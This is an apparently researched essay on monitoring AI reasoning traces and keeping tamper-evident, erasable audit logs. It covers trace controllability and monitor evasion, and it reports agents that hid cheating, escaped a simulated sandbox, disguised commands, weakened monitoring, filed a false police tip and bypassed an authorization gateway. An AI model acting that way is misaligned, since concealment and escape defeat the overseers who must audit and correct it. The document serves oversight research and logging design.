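A model that still needs to write out its reasoning could try to keep selected content out of its trace. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models were poor at controlling their traces, which suggested that a model would struggle to hide something even if it tried. That result did not hold for every developer's models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

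In its November study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can each increase this control. Both are ordinary parts of developing a reasoning model, so control may increase without anyone intending it. OpenAI bases its expectation that traces will become less useful on control and unwritten reasoning together, though it calls them imperfect proxies for monitorability.

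The UK institute's tests support the same conclusion. When researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, as 凤凰网科技 reports. They still struggled to do it throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. The tests measure whether models can omit content when instructed to, and the institute gives no figures for how often they omit things in normal use.

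A model would also have to realise that someone might be reading. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the episodes in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. These findings don't prove that the models were hiding misconduct, but they do make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Auditors know about this suspicion only because the models wrote it down, and if models stopped doing so, auditors could mistake the falling count for an improvement.

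Training can push a model to conceal its cheating, as Baker and colleagues found when they penalised models for writing about it. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, reports a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. When the training process had access to the trace and could reward it, the share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% rarer. An auditor who searched the traces for such words would have concluded that the model was cheating less. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the trace, the model mentioned its cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

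### How much hard tasks still force into text

The main reply to these findings is that the most worrying plans are complicated, and models still need to write out their reasoning for complicated work. Puduppully and colleagues' experiments support part of this. On problems with 15 operations, a model trained to answer without writing out its steps got 24.7% right, while the model that wrote them out got 98.8%. On problems with 20 operations, the scores were 18.0% and 83.3%, and always answering zero would have scored about 15%.

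But the same study shows that people cannot always read the text a model needs. The researchers trained another model on solutions with the first 30% of the sentences scrambled into a jumble of tokens. The model reproduced such jumbles, and none of its traces passed the checker, yet it solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems. Hard tasks may force a model to write something, but the writing stays readable mostly because the model learned from human text, and further training can change how it writes.

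The institute's results suggest that longer traces still help the auditor, since models struggled to leave content out of very long ones. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

This protection covers only tasks that need more reasoning than a model can do without writing, and that limit can change. If a model can solve mathematics problems that take a student 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning, auditors can no longer rely on traces to reveal reasoning below that level, at least in mathematics. Many harmful acts, such as leaking a password or quietly deleting a test, need much less reasoning. The protection is greater for a campaign lasting several days, because an agent has to carry intermediate results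 and plans from one step to the next, and some of these must go into its context, its files or its messages to other agents.

### Training for more informative traces

Developers could also train models to write traces that are more useful to a monitor. They could reward a model whenever a particular monitor catches its misbehaviour, but they would need to know in advance what misbehaviour to look for. *Monitorability Is Trainable* instead rewards traces that make the model's output easier to predict, whatever that output is.

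For each prompt, the model produces $n$ traces, each followed by an output. Take the output that followed trace $i$, and let $p_k$ be the probability the model gives to that output after trace $k$. The reward for trace $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_n}{n},$$

where $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are four traces and the output is a single token that means "disable the test". If this output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.275 and the reward is $\log(0.8/0.275) \approx 1.07$. If the traces are so vague that the output is equally likely after all of them, the reward is zero.

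A model could earn this reward by developing a private code, in which an innocent phrase reliably precedes cheating. To discourage this, the method penalises changes in what the model tends to do after a given trace. For example, if the model did not previously disable tests after writing "let me tidy up", it is penalised for starting to do so. The method also concentrates on the least informative traces, because traces can be informative on average but vague in the runs where the model misbehaves.

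In one test, the researchers started with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model they had trained to write shorter reasoning. A language-model judge scored its traces on a set of science questions for completeness and clarity, giving them 3.79 out of 4 before the shortening and 3.48 after. The new training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost score.

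A harder test used a small coding model trained to cheat on tests and conceal it. A monitor of its traces caught 1.4% of the cheats before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the training omitted the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheats, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. Training a model just to write traces of similar length raised detection to only 3.9%, so the gain didn't come from longer traces.

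This is real progress on a model with badly damaged traces, but the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the cheats. The reward also covers less than an auditor needs to know. A trace that reads "I will disable the test" predicts the action perfectly without revealing whether the agent thought the test was outdated or wanted to hide a failure. The method avoids teaching a model to evade any particular monitor, but it can't guarantee that the model will never learn to manipulate its trace. Developers also have to choose to use such training even though it conflicts with other goals, such as cheaper reasoning or, with unlearning methods like R²MU, traces that contain no dangerous facts.

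### Evidence from actions and activations

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that auditors can also examine a system's actions and outputs, so they may still have other evidence when a trace is misleading. A log of actions can expose cheating that the trace omits, but only if the action itself looks wrong.

The institute tested this by having models try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all episodes, so about $0.36 \times 0.45 \approx 16\%$ of all episodes ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most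 complicated actions. Much like reading traces, monitoring actions therefore works best against long, elaborate misconduct and worst against simple acts.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the trace catches more than checking actions alone, so auditors would catch less without it. Traces and actions can also help to check each other. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the traces helped to check the false tool calls. 凤凰网科技 writes that OpenAI's agents had tried to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but that their reasoning remained transparent when they did.

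Activations are harder for a model to falsify than written reasoning, because an auditor measures them directly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The later layers are, in order, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates further, a more thorough automated investigation, and people. Probes suit the first layer because they need very little extra computing, while investigations by agents and people require too many resources to run on everything.

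It is less certain how much an auditor can learn from probes beyond what the trace already shows. In the security experiment by Li, Ma and colleagues, probes could tell from DeepSeek-14B's activations whether its trace contained a given reasoning step, with AUC scores between 0.84 and 0.98. But a simple classifier that read only the text did about as well. The probes had apparently picked up what the model had just read in its own trace, which an auditor could also have read. To detect reasoning that never reached the text, researchers need examples in which they know what the model was concealing. They can build such examples by training models to misbehave in known ways, but a probe that works on them may miss concealed motives that arise in other ways.

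## How should logs be kept when some of what they hold must be erased?

An auditor who wants to compare an agent's reasoning with its actions needs complete, unaltered records of both, often months after the event. But the people named in those records may have good reasons to want them deleted. Suppose the shopper who moved house to get away from someone asks the company behind her shopping assistant to erase her old address. Two months later, a regulator asks whether the assistant ever sent customers' addresses to the wrong courier. The company can't give a full answer if it has deleted the log entries that contain her address, but if it has kept them, a thief or a curious employee can still find where she lived.

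Dangerous material creates the same conflict. When someone gets a model to explain how to make a toxin, the log that serves as evidence also contains the explanation.

### What a useful log contains

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action an agent takes:

- **Intent.** The tool call that the model proposed.
- **Policy evaluation.** The rules that the software checked, and the result.
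- **Human approval.** Who approved the action, what they saw and when.
- **Execution.** The command that actually ran.
- **Effects.** What changed, or the error that came back.
- **Context provenance.** The documents and earlier results that the agent was working from.
- **Code provenance.** The versions of the agent and its tools.
- **Delegation provenance.** Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority.

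Recording intent and execution separately would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where agents learned to run one command while appearing to run another.

A log of actions alone misses faults that begin in an agent's memory. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also record what information moves when the software summarises a conversation, writes a memory or restores an earlier state. In 240 test runs, half with planted faults, a log of tool calls caught 16.7% of the faults and the full records caught 98.3%. Neither produced a false alarm. The same researchers planted the faults and designed the records, so an independent test would probably find a smaller difference. The basic records take little time to make and about half a kilobyte each to store. Screenshots take far more space, since a thousand can fill gigabytes, and they may capture personal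 details unrelated to the task.

The agent must not be able to write to this log. Even an honest agent may misreport what it read or why it acted, so Shah and Kathrotia have ordinary software create each record and store it where the agent can't change it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the software should create the record when the event happens, since a record reconstructed later is easier to get wrong.

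*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the log on a separate computer that the agent has no password for. Every tool call has to pass through a gateway on that computer, which allows or refuses the call and records the decision. This works only if the agent has no other way to act. In tests with two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway, so the gateway had no record of it.

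### A tamper-evident log of three entries

A company may also be tempted to alter its own log, so auditors need a way to detect changes. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can find different data that produces the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint is computed from both the entry and the previous fingerprint.

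To allow erasure, the company encrypts each entry under its own key before adding it to the chain. If $m_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $k_i$ its key, $c_i$ the encrypted text (the ciphertext) and $h_i$ the hash, then

$$c_i = E(k_i, m_i), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1}, c_i).$$

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to compute by hand, but two-digit numbers are enough to show the principle. In this example, encryption adds the key to a number and keeps the last two digits of the sum. The hash $h_i$ is the remainder when $10h_{i-1} + c_i$ is divided by 97, starting from $h_0 = 0$. The shopping assistant logs an order number, a house number and a delivery fee.

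| Entry | Text | Key | Ciphertext | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order number | 25 | 41 | 66 | 66 |
| 2. House number | 14 | 73 | 87 | 68 |
| 3. Delivery fee | 60 | 18 | 78 | 79 |

For entry 2, the calculation is $10 \times 66 + 87 = 747$, which leaves a remainder of 68 when divided by 97. An auditor keeps a copy of the last hash, 79.

Suppose an employee changes the house number in entry 2 to 15, so the ciphertext becomes 88. The hash of entry 2 should now be 69, but the log contains 68. If the employee changes the hash to 69, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash should now be 89. The employee can correct that hash too and make the whole log consistent, but the last hash is then 89, while the auditor's copy of it is 79.

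If the company deletes entry 2, entry 3 directly follows entry 1 and its hash should be 59. The chain breaks just as it would after tampering. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires any retention policy to keep enough of the chain to check it.

The company erases only the key to entry 2, the number 73. Every ciphertext and hash stays the same, so the chain still ends in 79. But nobody can now read the house number, because 87 could stand for any number from 0 to 99, depending on the key. In a real system the guarantee is slightly weaker, because an attacker could in principle try every key, but there are far too many keys for this to be feasible.

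The auditor needs a copy of the last hash because, as Kodathala points out, someone with full control of the database can rewrite all of it, and the change is detectable only if the end of the chain is also held elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the hashes of a batch of entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single 32-byte value remains. They publish this value on a public blockchain, which no single company can edit. To check one entry in a batch of 1,024, an auditor needs only ten other hashes and none of the other entries. Publishing these values costs about $2.30 for 100,000 entries in batches of 100. If both sides already trust the same third party, that party can keep the hashes instead.

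### What remains after the key is gone

Destroying an entry's key erases the entry only if nobody can recreate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate each entry's key from a batch key, which comes from a single master key. This lets the company give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest, but it also lets the company recalculate a destroyed key. To erase one entry, it would have to destroy the master key and the batch key too, and lose access to many other entries. Independent random keys avoid this problem, and 100,000 of them at 32 bytes each take up only about 3.2 megabytes. The company then has to make sure that no backup of the key table survives.

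The company also has to find the right entries. The shopper asks it to erase her address without saying that the address is in entry 2, and a text search doesn't work on encrypted entries. An index of which entries concern which customer solves this, but the index is itself sensitive. An entry may also concern several people. If the assistant emailed the shopper and her sister together, destroying the key erases the sister's part of the record too, unless the company encrypted each person's details separately.

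*Agent Flight Recorder* never encrypts the tool's name or the time. An entry showing that a customer's assistant called a tool named "book clinic appointment" at two in the morning reveals a good deal even without its contents.

A hash can reveal its contents too, if it covers the original text instead of the ciphertext. If a log contains the plain hash of a ten-digit phone number, a computer that tests a billion numbers a second can try all 10 billion possibilities and find the right one within ten seconds. Longer entries are harder to guess, but someone who already suspects most of the text can still test guesses for the rest. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes for short identifiers, because nobody can test guesses against them without the key. *Mandato* (2026) keeps a hash commitment to each sensitive value, so the company can later prove what the value was without storing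 personal data in bulk in the log.

The assistant may also have stored the address outside the log, in a memory or a summary, and those copies have to be dealt with separately. Keeping data for auditors can make this harder. Shah and Kathrotia want companies to keep any part of a conversation that fed a memory for as long as the memory exists, so that investigators can trace the memory's source. Under this rule, a company that receives an erasure request has to delete both the memory and its source.

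None of this protects against entries that were false or missing from the start. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system can't guarantee that entries written after an attacker takes over the computer are true, or that every event reaches the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, but a second log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

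Zhao illustrates the remedy with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway has delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. The discrepancy is visible only when the agent's log is compared with the gateway's separately written record.

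Erasure makes such comparisons harder. An auditor can contradict the firm's claim by finding a single email without permission, but can support it only by matching every email with a permission. If the firm has destroyed the key to one recipient's address, the auditor can't match that email, and the claim becomes what Zhao calls undecidable. The firm could have the matching done before it erases anything, but later auditors would have to trust the result. A better solution is to put a keyed hash of the recipient in both records. Once the firm destroys the key to the hash, nobody can test a guess at the address, but auditors can still compare the two hashes.

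It is also uncertain whether unreadable ciphertext legally counts as erased. In 2018, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, concluded that making data on a blockchain practically inaccessible in this way comes close to the effect of erasure, but it did not treat the two as strictly the same. A company can reduce the doubt by deleting the ciphertext too. Kodathala's system clears the encrypted contents and leaves the row in place, which is possible if the chain is computed from a fingerprint of the contents rather than the contents themselves. Only the short fingerprint and whatever the row held in readable form then remain.

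### Who can read the reasoning traces

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning traces out of their log because traces vary between models and versions and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because AI companies' contracts may forbid customers to log them. Such a log can show what an agent did, but it can seldom show why the agent did it.

Many customers can't log the full trace. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems while they are running, compares what three large developers provided, according to their documentation in May 2026.

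| Developer | What customers could see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The raw trace, a summary or only a signature, depending on the setting |
| OpenAI | A summary |
| Google | The full trace in its web console, but only a signature through the programming interface |

The signature is a code the company can later use to confirm that its own model produced the trace. It contains nothing an auditor could read.

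Access has varied by model and has sometimes been narrower than the table suggests. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it began returning summaries of long traces and told developers who needed the raw text to contact its sales team. The same month, Google announced summaries for its programming interface, which reveal more than a signature but less than the full trace. But anyone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 can keep everything it writes.

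Companies have given several reasons for withholding traces. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it wanted to read the model's reasoning unaltered, so it did not want to train the trace to follow its content policies. A trace without that training may contain text the company doesn't want users to see. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage, since a rival can train its own model on the traces. Anthropic has said that summaries help prevent misuse, and that visible reasoning could help people find ways around a model's safeguards.

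The first of these reasons is a good argument against showing traces to the public. If customers read every trace, a company would be under pressure to make traces look presentable, and training for that can teach a model to hide its cheating. But none of the reasons justifies withholding traces from an auditor bound by confidentiality.

For now, outside auditors mostly need the company's permission to read raw traces. Wijk and colleagues could read those from the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI shared the transcripts. Without such access, auditors have to work from summaries. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) identified this as a problem for anyone evaluating a model after its release, and described the summaries as sanitised.

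Ansari counts access to traces as "currently deployable", meaning only that companies already sell some form of it. Ansari also rates it against twelve kinds of adversary, with three levels of skill in each of four roles, such as the developer or an ordinary user. The ratings are adequate against two kinds, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five.

Logs may also be deleted before an auditor needs them. OpenAI keeps its logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have it keep no content. Google keeps such logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. If someone discovers that an agent has been leaking customer data for four months, the AI provider's records of the first leaks may be gone, leaving only the log that the provider's customer kept.

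### What the law requires

The right to erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR applies, for example, when a company no longer needs someone's data or when that person withdraws the consent the company relied on. Even then, the company may keep data it needs to fulfil a legal duty, or to bring or defend a legal claim.

Regulators have disagreed about whether the right to erasure applies to a model's weights. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people can demand erasure from a company's records but not from the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a stricter view in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, which regulators have to judge case by case. If a company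 trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order the company to erase the training data or even the model. Pythia-6.9b would be hard to call anonymous by this standard, because Subramani and colleagues extracted email addresses and phone numbers from it.

The right remedy is also unclear. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, recommends that regulators treat unlearning as a partial remedy and match the measure to the harm, from targeted unlearning in minor cases to deletion of the whole model in serious ones. Kolpakov's *The AI right to unlearn* notes that experts disagree on what counts as successful erasure from a model.

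The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some logs to be kept. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use such systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, and according to Zhao they now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what people use it for, and a general chatbot does not count merely because it is powerful.

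When the duties do apply, each law makes some exceptions for the other. The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure where another law requires it to keep the data, while the AI Act's six-month rule does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The most natural reading is that a company should keep for six months only what it needs to explain the system's behaviour. A log with a separate key for each entry would suit this reading, because the company could erase irrelevant personal details early and leave the rest intact. But nobody can be sure this reading is right until regulators or courts have decided a case.

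The Act also does not specify what the logs must prove. Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Standards bodies are still drafting the technical details. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents. But LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that these laws do not specify what evidence a developer must keep. A company could therefore report an incident on time after its logs had expired.

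### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can override a deletion policy, as one did with OpenAI's in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. The newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work, and suspected that some of that evidence was in conversations users had deleted. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

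OpenAI normally removed deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. The order required it to keep them for users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and for most companies that used its models through the API. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from retaining their data, since it had no logs of theirs to preserve.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, most of whom had nothing to do with the case, on the mere suspicion that their chats might contain something relevant. Some users also tried to intervene, and one compared the order to mass surveillance. Judge Wang rejected these requests, and on 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. OpenAI said it stored the chats separately, where only a small legal and security team could access them.

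OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved on 9 October. The chats already saved stayed available for the lawsuit, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from accounts the publishers had flagged. In a later dispute, the court ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

For more than four months, people who pressed "delete" did not get the deletion they had been promised. Key destruction would not have avoided this, because a company that destroys keys after such an order is destroying evidence. It would have to stop destroying them and could at most hand them to someone else. The customers with no retention were protected because their records had never existed, but an auditor would therefore have had nothing to examine.

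### Weighing accountability against security

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for keeping readable records. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several besides the Hugging Face attack: OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. The paper argues that AI systems must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to examine them. In the police case, a record of the message would establish that the tip was false, but investigators would need the agent's reasoning and the material it had read to find out whether it had invented the accusation or misunderstood a document.

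RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, part of a security guide from the American research organisation, instead recommends that operators disable, encrypt or purge stored memory once they no longer need it, which fits the evidence on poisoned memories. Doing so prevents a system from reusing dangerous queries, exposing private data or acting on tool results from an earlier session.

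Keeping logs separate from retrievable memory removes much of this conflict. RAND is concerned with memory that an AI system can retrieve. An operator can purge that memory and still keep a log that the agent can't access, so a dangerous query in the log can't return to the agent's context. An auditor loses little from the purge if the log was complete.

People can steal a log even if agents can't read it. A company can reduce this risk by keeping less. Zhao recommends that the second, independent record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on who can see it and for how long. For a claim about approvals, that means the time, the permission and a keyed hash of the recipient, but not the text of the email. The company could delete full conversations and traces after a short time by default and keep them longer only for runs that a monitor or a person has flagged.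 However, some misconduct comes to light long after the unflagged records have been deleted.

A company could also split the keys to its traces with an independent body, so that neither could read a trace alone. Shah and Kathrotia describe a similar arrangement in a national identity system for agents, where two public agencies each hold part of the link between an agent and its legal owner, and anyone who wants to identify the owner has to compel both. But to erase a trace for certain, both holders would have to destroy their shares of the key, or one would have to destroy its share and prove that it had kept no copy.

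Weapons knowledge is the hardest case. If a model has given someone working instructions for a toxin, an auditor needs the text to judge how serious the failure was, but the danger grows with each additional reader and each month the text is kept. A small group of qualified reviewers could read the entry, record their judgement in the log, and then have the key destroyed. Anyone who later doubted the judgement could confirm that nobody had altered the entry, but could not check whether the reviewers were right.
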